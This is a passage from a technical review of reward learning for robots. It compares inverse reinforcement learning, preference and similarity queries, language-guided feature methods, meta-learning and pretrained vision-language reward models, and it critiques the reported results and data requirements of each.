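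Collecting new comparisons during training does not always fix the learned reward either. Tien and colleagues added comparisons involving the latest policy's trajectories over 50 rounds, but the reward still produced poor policies despite its low test error. They also tried penalising the policy when a classifier detected that it had left the training data, but the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors and did even worse.

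### Choosing comparisons and giving reasons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Calm water predicts success in recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere.

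IMPEC estimates which trajectory's rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then asks a person to compare that trajectory with others to find its place in an ordered list. Each placement also implies comparisons with the rest of the list, which the person does not have to make. Average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65 in a task with lava and from 3.51 to 7.21 in a variant where the goal moved, but barely changed in two other tasks. With 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning six times (p = 0.082), so the evidence that IMPEC fails less often is weak. Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to match IMPEC's consistency, five times the 300 answers IMPEC used.

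Another remedy is to ask people why they prefer a trajectory. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with robots that had to pick, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. In training, they always made the larger cube red for picking and pulling and blue for pushing and placing, then swapped the colours for the test.

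ReCouPLe represents each trajectory as a list of numbers and uses a language model to turn a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the same space. It splits each trajectory's list into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the preference and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. The table shows how often the learned reward picked the right trajectory after the colour swap, averaged over the four tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

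| Training | State inputs | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 80.6% | 32.3% |
| Four tasks together, no reasons | 86.4% | 70.5% |
| Four tasks together, with reasons | 87.8% | 98.5% |

When each task had its own reward, rewards learned from images were much less reliable than those learned from states. The image-based rewards had 95% accuracy before the swap, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. Training on all four tasks together more than doubled their accuracy after the swap, presumably because no single colour was right for every task. Adding reasons then made the image-based rewards more reliable than the state-based ones, so the large initial error was avoidable even with raw input.

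Adding comparisons with the same false clue helped little unless they came with reasons. With reasons, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on picking from 82% to 91% in a two-task experiment with state inputs. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. However, all the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and the stated reason was always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

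*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a related idea to demonstrations. If a feature varies widely across demonstrations, the robot treats it as underspecified, explains its uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. The robot recovered the reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones. But a false clue that never varies, such as an elbow that is always high, would look well specified, so the robot would have no reason to ask about it.

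Changes to the scene can help distinguish between features that corrections to the robot's movement leave ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tests feature learning when either a laptop or a cup could explain a person's corrections. When trained only on corrections to the robot's movement, all the models assigned high values to the area where the laptop and cup had initially stood, and none learned that the feature concerned the laptop itself. In a simpler test with the laptop, only a model that represented relations between objects learned a consistent feature from both movement corrections and changes to the scene.

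## Experiments that add structure by human teaching or by design

If demonstrations can't distinguish a wrong feature from the right one, the designer or a teacher has to supply the missing information. The designer can restrict the form of the reward, and a teacher can tell the robot what matters. In FERL, the teacher moves the robot's arm to record feature traces, which teach one feature at a time. Other methods need less input from the teacher, or a different kind, and each relies on assumptions that can be wrong.

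### Two penalties on the shape of the reward

Finn and colleagues asked people for nothing beyond the demonstrations. They relied instead on the two extra penalties in guided cost learning. Write r(t) for the reward at step t of a trajectory. The first penalty, which applies to the demonstrations and to the robot's own samples, is

sum over t of [(r(t+1) − r(t)) − (r(t) − r(t−1))]²

The square bracket is zero when the reward changes by the same amount at every step, so this penalty favours rewards that change steadily. Rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have no penalty. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4 also start at 0 and end at 4, but have a penalty of 0² + 4² + (−4)² = 32. Sudden jumps are often a sign of overfitting, and they make it harder to train a new policy on the reward.

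The second penalty applies only to the demonstrations and suits tasks that end at a target:

sum over t of [max(0, r(t−1) − r(t) − 1)]²

Finn and colleagues describe the penalty as favouring a reward that rises at every step. But the formula as printed gives zero unless the reward falls by more than 1 in a single step, so it does not penalise a flat reward. Replacing −1 with +1 would match their description, because the reward would then have to rise by at least 1 per step to avoid the penalty.

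They tested each penalty by leaving it out in simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks. The first penalty improved performance in all four settings and the second in three. Without the first, the arm failed to get the peg into the hole. The network for that task had about 16,000 parameters, but there were only 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each, or 2,000 recorded states.

With these penalties, the engineer doesn't have to list features but must judge what shape the reward should take. Like a smooth network, the first penalty blurs changes in the reward that should be abrupt. The second would work badly for stirring, because the spoon keeps returning to the same states and a reward that depends on the state can't keep rising throughout the task.

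### Robot results from 20 and 30 demonstrations

Finn and colleagues tested two tasks on a real PR2 robot: placing a plate gently in one slot of a dish rack, and pouring almonds from one cup into another. Their appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the plate task and 30 for pouring, while the main text gives a range of 25 to 30.

For the plate, the demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the robot learned at a tenth position between them. For pouring, people moved the target cup around a rectangle of 28 × 13 cm. The robot had to locate the cup from camera images. An autoencoder trained on the same 30 demonstrations reduced each image to two points.

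The table compares guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that does not improve its sampling distribution as it learns. The pouring figures show what percentage of the 15 almonds ended up in the target cup.

| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained alongside | Guided cost learning: new policy on finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
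| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the inputs | 0% | 0% | – |

The plate result is strong evidence that deep IRL does not always need many demonstrations. The network also compared well with simpler rewards. A quadratic reward, which is a weighted sum of the inputs and their products, failed completely at pouring. When Finn and colleagues wrote a reward for the plate task by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

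But the inputs were far from raw. For the plate task, the network received the positions of three points on the gripper relative to the target, and the velocities of those points, so it didn't have to learn that the gripper's distance from the slot mattered more than its place in the room. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn rewards directly from pixels, but failed. They attribute this to too many rewards fitting the data. The final reward for pouring also worked poorly when used to train a new policy.

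### Objects that attract, repel or turn the hand

Another option is to assume that a person's corrections concern particular objects. *Learning from Physical Human Feedback* (Shek, Su and colleagues, 2022) does this with Object Preference Adaptation (OPA), which learns a policy instead of a reward but must still work out what each correction means.

In OPA's training data, an object either attracts or repels the robot's hand, and the hand either ignores the object's orientation or matches it with a fixed rotation. A network calculates each object's push or pull from the object's distance and direction and a few numbers that store the preference for that object. The hand moves in the direction of the combined pushes and pulls. Shek and colleagues trained the network on computer-generated paths, so this stage needed no human demonstrations.

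Suppose the robot is carrying a can past an inspector, who pulls it closer and turns the label towards herself. OPA learns from this correction as follows.

1. It keeps only the starting and final poses of the pull and interpolates between them, on the assumption that the inspector cares where the can ends up and not how it gets there.
2. It runs the current policy from the starting pose and measures how far the result differs from the interpolated movement.
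3. It adjusts the stored preferences and rotations to reduce the difference, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

A new object starts halfway between attraction and repulsion, so the robot more or less ignores it. Because the preferences and rotations are continuous, a correction can produce behaviour that was not in the training data.

On a real seven-joint arm, OPA presented the can well in five new scenes after one correction in one scene. FERL and Unified, another method that learns small networks from scratch, received ten corrections each. Unified matched OPA in the original scene but did worse in the new ones. FERL did worst, although it was still improving at the two-minute training limit.

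A weighted sum of exactly the right two features did best. Shek and colleagues then gave the same method a longer list, which contained distances to the person and to five irrelevant objects, as well as 180 possible rotation features. The method still brought the can almost as close to the person but often held it at the wrong angle. A long list of features can therefore bring back much of the ambiguity that a short list removes.

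With OPA, a person doesn't have to repeat corrections, but the robot has to identify every object and know its position and orientation. OPA can't represent preferences about timing, and the way it processes corrections discards any preference about the path itself. If someone pushed the arm away from a wet patch that the robot had not detected, OPA could only change the preferences for the objects it already had. Even a correct preference could be too strong. The robot's attraction to the inspector sometimes kept it from ever reaching its goal, so Shek and colleagues added a planner that forced it to finish there.

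### Asking which movements are alike

People can't always break down what they care about into separate features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses similarity queries, in which a person watches three trajectories and picks the two most alike. Two routes that keep the cup low and far from the laptop should count as similar, even if one goes left and the other right.

A network φ summarises each trajectory as a short list of numbers. Let d be the squared distance between two summaries. If the person chooses A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

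L = max(0, d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α) + max(0, d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α)

The margin α is how much closer A and B should be to each other than either is to C. With α = 1, d(A,B) = 1, d(A,C) = 3 and d(B,C) = 1.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. Training then brings A and B closer together or moves C away from B.

A reward network then takes the summary as input and learns from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. Bobu and colleagues did not test the summaries with IRL from demonstrations.

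In simulation, a trajectory of the robot arm contained 2,037 numbers, and the simulated person cared about four features. After 100 similarity queries, SIRL's summaries were no better for learning rewards than those of an untrained network. After 1,000 queries, they were better than those of an autoencoder or a network trained on the same number of preference comparisons. Pretraining on preferences often did worse than no pretraining, perhaps because the network had learned features that only happened to correlate with those preferences.

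Bobu and colleagues then ran a study with ten people and only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one network on all 1,000 answers. This network predicted the two features about twice as well as an untrained network (p < 0.0001).

Each person also answered 100 preference queries about an assigned scenario, such as keeping an empty mug near the laptop but high above a smoky kitchen table. Bobu and colleagues used 70 of these answers to train a reward and the other 30 to test it. Rewards built on SIRL's summaries predicted the preferred trajectory more accurately than those built on an untrained network (p = 0.025). The advantage remained when the summaries came only from the other nine people (p = 0.043), so a new user may benefit from other people's answers.

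The benefit was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers had also told participants which two features to consider, so it is less certain that similarity queries can uncover features on their own. Some participants found it hard to choose when the features conflicted, for example when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another in distance from the laptop.

With SIRL, people don't have to name features or move the robot, but collecting hundreds of answers makes sense only if many tasks or users share the same features. Mistakes at this stage are also hard to undo. Some participants judged movements differently depending on the camera angle. If a tilted cup looks level on the screen, people may call a tilted and a level movement similar, and the network may learn the same summary for both. A reward built on that fixed summary could not penalise the tilt, however many preferences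 the user gave.

### Letting a language model propose features

A person can often name the relevant feature in a few words, and a language model may be able to infer it from a demonstration. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) used this idea in ALGAE, a method described in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. ALGAE starts with an incomplete list of features, fits their weights to the demonstrations, and plans the best trajectory under the resulting reward. A language model compares this trajectory with the demonstration, suggests one missing feature that could explain the difference, and writes code to calculate it. The process repeats until the planned trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

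The table shows results for a simulated arm carrying a cup, tested after the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. For the third column, the language model listed features from a description of the task without seeing a demonstration.

| What mattered | Reward from raw state | Features from description | ALGAE | Random trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
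| Laptop | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Table | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Cup's orientation | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Person | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from all 97 numbers in the raw state was about as useful as choosing a trajectory at random. This is only weak evidence against deep IRL, because Peng and colleagues do not specify a deep network for this baseline and assume linear rewards in the rest of their method.

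On a real legged robot with an arm, ALGAE learned from three demonstrations per task. It outperformed a language model that set both the features and their weights without demonstrations, partly because the language model included irrelevant objects in its reward.

ALGAE replaces the engineer's feature list and requires only demonstrations from the user. However, the simulated experiments used the true features to decide when the reward was good enough, whereas a real user would have to judge the robot's behaviour. ALGAE also works only when the language model's predictions match what the user wants.

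### Telling a network what to ignore

Language can also guide a network without turning the reward into a weighted sum of features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) represents a scene with 19 numbers that give the positions of the hand, person, laptop and table, and the hand's orientation. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0).

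The training procedure adds random noise to one number at a time and calculates

mask loss = sum of (1 − m) × |reward with noise − reward without noise|

It adds this loss, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the usual maximum-entropy loss. If noise in the person's position changes the reward by 0.4, the mask loss increases by 0.4 when that position is irrelevant and doesn't increase when it is relevant. The demonstrations still have to show how the relevant numbers affect the reward.

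The experiments compared Masked IRL with a similar network that received the instruction but had no mask. Simulated people could want the cup near to or far from the table, laptop, person or person's face, care about its orientation, or be indifferent to any of these. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, and the network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many to rank trajectories equally well. Since both methods learned from the same states and demonstrations, this is good evidence that irrelevant inputs account for much of deep IRL's need for data. But the experiments only compared deep methods, so they don't show how Masked IRL would compare with a weighted sum of well-chosen features.

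Two experts then recorded 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot, covering 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues used the learned reward to choose one of the test trajectories, and measured how far it fell short of the best one. Masked IRL reduced this shortfall by 44.8% compared with the network without a mask, or by 59.4% when the masks were correct. The researchers did not train a new policy on the reward, so this tests only how well the reward ranks existing trajectories.

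### Vague instructions and wrong masks

A simpler way to use a mask is to zero every number it marks as irrelevant. This worked when the masks were correct but did badly with the language model's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Once a relevant number is zeroed, the network can't learn its effect from the demonstrations. Masked IRL instead penalises the network for using that number, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a mistaken mask.

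Real instructions may also be vague, such as "Stay away" or "Table". Masked IRL gives the language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and asks it to make the instruction more specific. If the demonstration makes a detour round the laptop, the model might return "Stay away from the laptop". Its suggestions included the correct instruction 76.4% of the time.

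The next table shows how accurate the masks were. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Clarified by the language model | 0.705 | 0.882 |
| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Hwang and colleagues state that clarification improved every measure, but recall fell slightly. The drop matters because training penalises the correct dependence on any relevant number that is missed. Marking an extra number as relevant is less harmful, since it only leaves more ambiguity for the demonstrations to resolve.

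On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions ranked trajectories correctly 21.4% more often than the unmasked network with vague instructions. This result may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. They also tested only preferences about one feature at a time. When a demonstration avoids both a person and a laptop, the language model may return an instruction for each, so training can include an instruction that the demonstrator didn't mean.

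Masked IRL needs fewer demonstrations because each one comes with a short instruction. Someone must also describe every number in the state to the language model, which would be much harder with pixels.

### Correcting the feature list in words

A feature list that suits one scene may be wrong for a later one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which revises the list whenever a user corrects the robot in words. If the user objects to coffee near a laptop, FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, extend that feature to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It then sets the feature weights from demonstrations.

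In seven grid-world scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same scale from worst to best trajectory. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. A method that could only remove features from a long list scored 1.00 when removal was enough, but 0.43 when the task also required adding one. The scenarios covered each combination of FLEX's three operations, so they show that the operations work but not how often users would need them.

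Twelve people then typed a series of five corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding their intentions (p = 0.006) and for performing the task (p = 0.035), but their ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance and showed participants the desired trajectory, so the study did not test whether people could express preferences of their own.

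With FLEX, users don't have to program features, but it relies on the language model's common sense and can fail when a preference is personal or unusual. For example, someone might want a cup kept away from a laptop but close to a phone. If FLEX combines both into one feature for electronic devices, the laptop and phone share a weight, and the robot cannot learn from demonstrations to treat them differently. FLEX also uses corrections only to decide which features matter, so telling the robot to stay even further from the laptop would not directly increase that feature's weight.

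## Experiments that take structure from other tasks and pretrained models

A household robot that has learned to fetch cups, plates and vases should need fewer demonstrations to learn to fetch a kettle. All these tasks involve getting around furniture and recognising objects from any side. If a reward network has already learned this, the new demonstrations only have to show what is different about the kettle. This approach needs data from earlier tasks that resemble the new one, but nobody has to list features or answer questions.

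### Learning where to start

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) looked for starting parameters of a reward network from which a few steps of ordinary maximum-entropy fitting lead to a good reward. Their method, MandRIL, is a form of meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. One update of the starting parameters θ goes as follows.

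1. The algorithm picks a batch of training tasks and, for each task, two separate groups of demonstrations.
2. For the first group, it computes the gradient of the loss L₁, the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, in the same way as Wulfmeier and colleagues' grid method.
3. It takes one step, φ = θ − α∇L₁(θ), which gives each task its own parameters φ.
4. It calculates L₂(φ), the loss of the adapted reward on the second group of demonstrations.
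5. It works out how L₂(φ) depends on the starting values θ and changes θ to reduce the total over the batch.

The last step differentiates through the third step, so by the chain rule the gradient is (I − αH)∇L₂(φ), where H contains the second derivatives of L₁ at θ.

A small example shows how MandRIL differs from fitting one reward to all the tasks at once. Suppose the network gives a vase the reward a × b, and the loss is half the squared error, for simplicity. The vase is the goal in half the tasks, where its reward should be 1, and an obstacle in the other half, where it should be −1. Fitting all the tasks together leads to ab = 0, and if b is 0, any value of a fits equally well. From a = 1 and b = 0, a gradient step with α = 0.1 moves the vase's reward only to 0.1 or −0.1. From a = 3.16 and b = 0, the same step moves it to 1 or −1, whichever the task requires. MandRIL's update therefore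 increases a, although this doesn't change the reward before adaptation.

### Five demonstrations in a new house

Xu and colleagues first tested MandRIL on 80 × 80 pixel images of terrain and three figures from a video game. The agent had to reach one figure, avoid the other two and prefer dirt to grass. The researchers gave demonstrations with the figures in one arrangement, then moved the figures and tested the adapted reward. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while a network trained from scratch needed 20 or more to match it. MandRIL also did better than the alternatives with figures that appeared in no training task.

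The second test used simulated houses, where an agent had to go to an object or room, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. It had 1,004 training tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds.

| Test | From scratch | Pretrained on all tasks together | MandRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar houses, navigation | 87.9% | 83.7% | 90.7% |
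| Familiar houses, pick and place | 42.4% | 37.3% | 52.3% |
| New houses, navigation | 89.9% | 89.7% | 91.0% |
| New houses, pick and place | 48.1% | 38.3% | 56.3% |

Most of the benefit on pick-and-place tasks carried over to new houses. Ordinary pretraining did worse than no pretraining, so data from other tasks was not enough by itself. The new demonstrations were also essential, since MandRIL's overall success rate before adaptation was only 20.7% in familiar houses and 25.3% in new ones.

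Xu and colleagues report overall success rates for MandRIL of 77.3% in familiar houses and 82.6% in new ones, compared with 65.4% and 76.5% for training from scratch. MandRIL's totals don't match its separate results for navigation and the other tests. The other methods' totals imply that navigation made up about half the tests in familiar houses and two-thirds in new ones. With those proportions, MandRIL's totals would be about 72% and 80%, which roughly halves its advantage over training from scratch.

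The inputs also made the task easier than learning from camera images. The reward network received images in which the simulator had already labelled each pixel with one of 61 object classes, so it didn't have to learn to recognise objects. Like the grid method, MandRIL needs known dynamics and a manageable number of states.

### Pulling related rewards towards their average

Xu and colleagues interpret their starting values as a prior, which favours rewards close to θ. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added such a preference directly to the fitting. Each task has its own weights, and the gradient for task i is

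(expert's feature totals) − (model's feature totals) − λ(θᵢ − average θ over all tasks)

The test used a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Every cell had its own adjustable reward, and the three tasks differed only in how much gold and silver were worth. Suppose a lava cell has a current reward of 0 in the new task and an average of −3 over all tasks, and λ is 0.1. If the expert never enters the cell and the model enters it 0.05 times per trajectory, the gradient is 0 − 0.05 + 0.1 × (−3 − 0) = −0.35, of which −0.3 comes from the average over the tasks.

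With 1,000 demonstrations of each of the other two tasks, the method learned a nearly optimal reward from two demonstrations of the new task in all five runs. Ordinary IRL needed at least 50, even in its best run. The figure in the abstract is "hundreds", but the experiment stopped at 100 demonstrations. Treating all the demonstrations as one task failed on two of the three tasks, much as ordinary pretraining had failed for Xu and colleagues.

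The two demonstrations were enough partly because all three tasks used the same map. Each cell had its own reward, so the learner could find out from the other tasks where the lava was but not how to recognise it. That knowledge would be useless on a different map.

Gleave and Habryka also tried meta-learning with neural rewards and adversarial IRL on a simulated car between two hills with a flag on each. When the correct flag kept its colour but changed sides at random between episodes, adversarial IRL could not reliably learn the task from 100 demonstrations, and meta-learning could not help. They suspect that adversarial IRL struggles when the expert has two distinct ways of behaving. New policies also usually failed to learn from the final reward, even when the policy trained alongside it had done well.

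### Task progress across different bodies

A video of a person doing a task can show a robot what success looks like, even if the robot can't copy the movements. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a reward from videos of several bodies doing the same task. The reward measures how close the current image is to the finished task.

An encoder turns each video frame into a list of 32 numbers. Training uses a loss called temporal cycle-consistency, which works on two videos at a time.

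1. Take frame t of the first video and compare its encoding with every frame of the second. Average the second video's encodings, giving a frame at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d²).
2. Compare this average with every frame of the first video in the same way. The weights now give a probability βₖ of returning to each frame k.
3. The loss is (Σ kβₖ − t)², the squared difference between the expected return frame and the starting frame.

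If the process starts at frame 40 and the expected return frame is 46, the loss is (46 − 40)² = 36. To keep the loss low, the encoder has to give similar numbers to frames from the same stage of the task, whichever body is doing it, and nobody has to label which frames match.

The reward for a state is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the encoding of the current image, g is the average encoding of the videos' last frames, and κ sets the scale.

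Zakka and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation where three sticks of different lengths and a gripper swept three blocks into a zone. The longest stick could push all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. For each test, the researchers trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies, then used the resulting reward to train the fourth.

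The results are learning curves over five seeds. In all four tests, the new body learned faster with this learned reward than with the others. It also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, which gives no guidance until the first block reaches the zone. The new body needed no demonstrations of its own, but it took between 75,000 and 500,000 environment steps to train. The policy received the positions of the agent and blocks, so only the reward was computed from images.

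The encoder started with weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To test whether this pretraining was enough, Zakka and colleagues tried SimCLR, another way of training an encoder without labels. When trained on ImageNet alone, the SimCLR encoder worked fairly well for the long stick but poorly for the medium one. When trained only on the sweeping videos, it did poorly on both. General visual features helped, but the reward also needed training on how the task progresses.

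XIRL transferred across bodies but not to a new task, and it required every training video to end in success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) questions this requirement and studies videos that may end in failure.

### Making failures by playing videos backwards

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward network that can score a new task. The network takes an instruction and the video frames so far, and predicts what fraction of the task is complete. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the training target is t/T. If the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is 0 for every frame.

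They rewound successful videos to give the network examples of failure. For example, in a ten-frame recording of a robot reaching for a cup, frames 1 to 6 followed by frames 5, 4 and 3 look like a grasp that slipped. The network's targets for this sequence rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

The network could also have predicted progress by counting frames. The researchers made this harder by marking only the first frame's position in the sequence. When they marked every position, the reward rose more consistently during successful videos of unseen tasks, but became worse at distinguishing success from failure. A reward that only counted frames would get a perfect score for consistency, so a high score is weak evidence of a good reward.

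The training data consisted of five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks and about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The table shows the results on 17 unseen tasks when the researchers removed one part of the training. Both measures are rank correlations, and the best possible score is 1.

| Training | Progress in successful videos | Ranking of failures, near-successes and successes |
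|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without Open X-Embodiment | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Without the 100 local demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The 100 demonstrations from the target environment mattered far more for recognising failure than the 356,000 from elsewhere. Two earlier pretrained rewards, LIV and RoboCLIP, scored about zero on the first measure without further training.

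Zhang and colleagues then used the reward to improve policies on eight unseen simulated tasks. After 100,000 environment steps, the typical success rate was 79%, about twice that of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. Three of the five differed from the training tasks in scene, arrangement or wording, and the other two were similar to them.

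These tests were favourable in some ways. The researchers chose simulated tasks on which the starting policy already behaved reasonably, and most of these tasks looked like the training tasks. A person also had to tell the real robot when it had succeeded. That signal alone doesn't explain the gain, because in simulation a policy trained only on success bonuses stayed near zero.

### Scoring the end of an attempt

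*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language models, which take both images and text, to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). The training set had 45,072 scored episodes. Some were real attempts that people had scored, and others were videos of successful attempts that the researchers had cut short or paired with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf.

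They tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. Their larger model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.691, and the larger model had an error of 0.892 before fine-tuning. Always guessing 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common.

Training on the made-up failures reduced the smaller model's average error from 1.450 to 0.845. But it barely changed the error on the 1,000 real policy attempts in the test (0.797 without them and 0.806 with them). Much of the improvement may therefore come from testing the model on the same kinds of made-up failure that it saw in training.

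The researchers also used the larger model as the reward for a real robot arm on two new tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person judging success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's rewards gave much better results than those from a leading general-purpose robotics model, but rewards from a person worked best. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts per run. RoboReward saves that work, which matters more when there are many tasks.

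In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained on it. Tien and colleagues had instead found accurate rewards that produced terrible policies. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues started from policies that already imitated demonstrations, which probably kept the robot closer to familiar behaviour than training from scratch would.

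### What the rewards learn from, and how much data they use

Only the first two methods in the next table are strictly IRL, because they infer a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. XIRL and ReWiND also use demonstrations, but mainly as a record of how a task progresses, while RoboReward learns from scores.

| Method | Training signal | Data from other tasks or bodies | Data for the new task or body |
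|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL (houses) | Expert behaviour | Demonstrations of 1,004 tasks | 5 demonstrations |
| Gleave and Habryka | Expert behaviour | 2,000 demonstrations | 2 demonstrations |
| XIRL (sweeping) | Matching stages in successful videos | 3,000 demonstrations, plus ImageNet | 75,000 to 500,000 environment steps |
| ReWiND (simulation) | Time elapsed in successful videos | 100 local demonstrations and about 356,000 other trajectories, plus pretrained encoders | An instruction, success signals and 100,000 environment steps |
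| RoboReward | Progress scores | 45,072 scored episodes, plus a pretrained vision-language model | An instruction and 6,000 robot steps |

The difference in training signal matters for the robot carrying coffee past a laptop. The demonstrator's detour is evidence about the laptop, and IRL looks for a reward that explains it. RoboReward's scale concerns only the final state, so if the instruction is to move the cup across the desk, a cup that passes over the keyboard and arrives safely should get a 5. For the detour to count, the user would have to mention the laptop, and even then the final state might not show which route the cup took.

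None of these methods uses less data overall than learning a single task from scratch. Gleave and Habryka's two demonstrations replaced at least 50, saving 48 or more, but the other tasks required 2,000. At 48 per task, the method would need about 42 new tasks on the same map to make up for those 2,000. But other laboratories had already made Open X-Embodiment's recordings for their own purposes, so reusing them takes computing time but no more of the demonstrators' time.

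### Robots and scenes outside the training data

RoboReward's test set shares no task descriptions with its training set, but both draw on the same collections of recordings, so the test measures performance on new instructions more than on new robots. Errors still varied across the test set. RoboReward's error was 1.394 on recordings from one two-armed robot, about twice its average, and Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.37 on one collection to 1.491 on another.

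ReWiND also gave poor rewards for a successful demonstration of a two-armed task, passing a sponge from one hand to the other and scrubbing a plate. Zhang and colleagues suspect the causes were a lack of two-armed recordings in their Open X-Embodiment data and a camera angle that hid the sponge. The full collection has some two-armed recordings, including those in RoboReward's test set, so the gap must have been in the subset they used.

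Later benchmarks test such differences more directly. *RoboValue* (2026) changes the robot or the environment but keeps the task goals the same. When the robot changed, models mostly kept their strengths, but recognising success carried over better than remembering which intermediate steps the robot had completed. Adjusting a model with a single demonstration helped only partly after such a change. *HELP* (2026) points out that RoboReward's benchmark mainly covers short tasks and scores only their endings, so it wouldn't reveal poor memory for intermediate steps.

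*D&A* (2026) introduces a test of 54 trajectories from 14 tasks, collected so that no model could have trained on them. Two methods that use pretrained models without further training, TOPReward and GVL, scored only 0.24 and 0.27. They tended to assign some progress even when the video showed a different task from the one in the instruction. Models trained further on rewards could distinguish matching videos and instructions from mismatched ones. The paper's own method beat simple prompting of a strong vision-language model by 0.23, but the same team designed both the method and the test.

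*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, recommends testing rewards on failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries as well as on new tasks and robots. Such tests can expose shortcuts that work only on one dataset. Reward errors can also limit what a policy learns. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested two reward models on about 10,000 trajectories from each of four groups of simulated tasks. Both did poorly on the Goal group, where policies also improved least.

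## Road-scale studies: driving data and Google Maps

In most of the experiments so far, people gave tens or hundreds of demonstrations. Drivers can provide far more with little extra effort, because a vehicle's sensors or a phone can record ordinary journeys. If deep IRL's main problem is a shortage of demonstrations, it should do well on driving data.

### A golf cart on footpaths

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) applied deep maximum-entropy IRL to driving data from a converted golf cart in Milton Keynes, England. Over a year, 13 people drove the cart more than 120 km along footpaths and cycle lanes. The researchers cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. Those lengths add up to 375 km, so the average stretch of path appears in about three trajectories.

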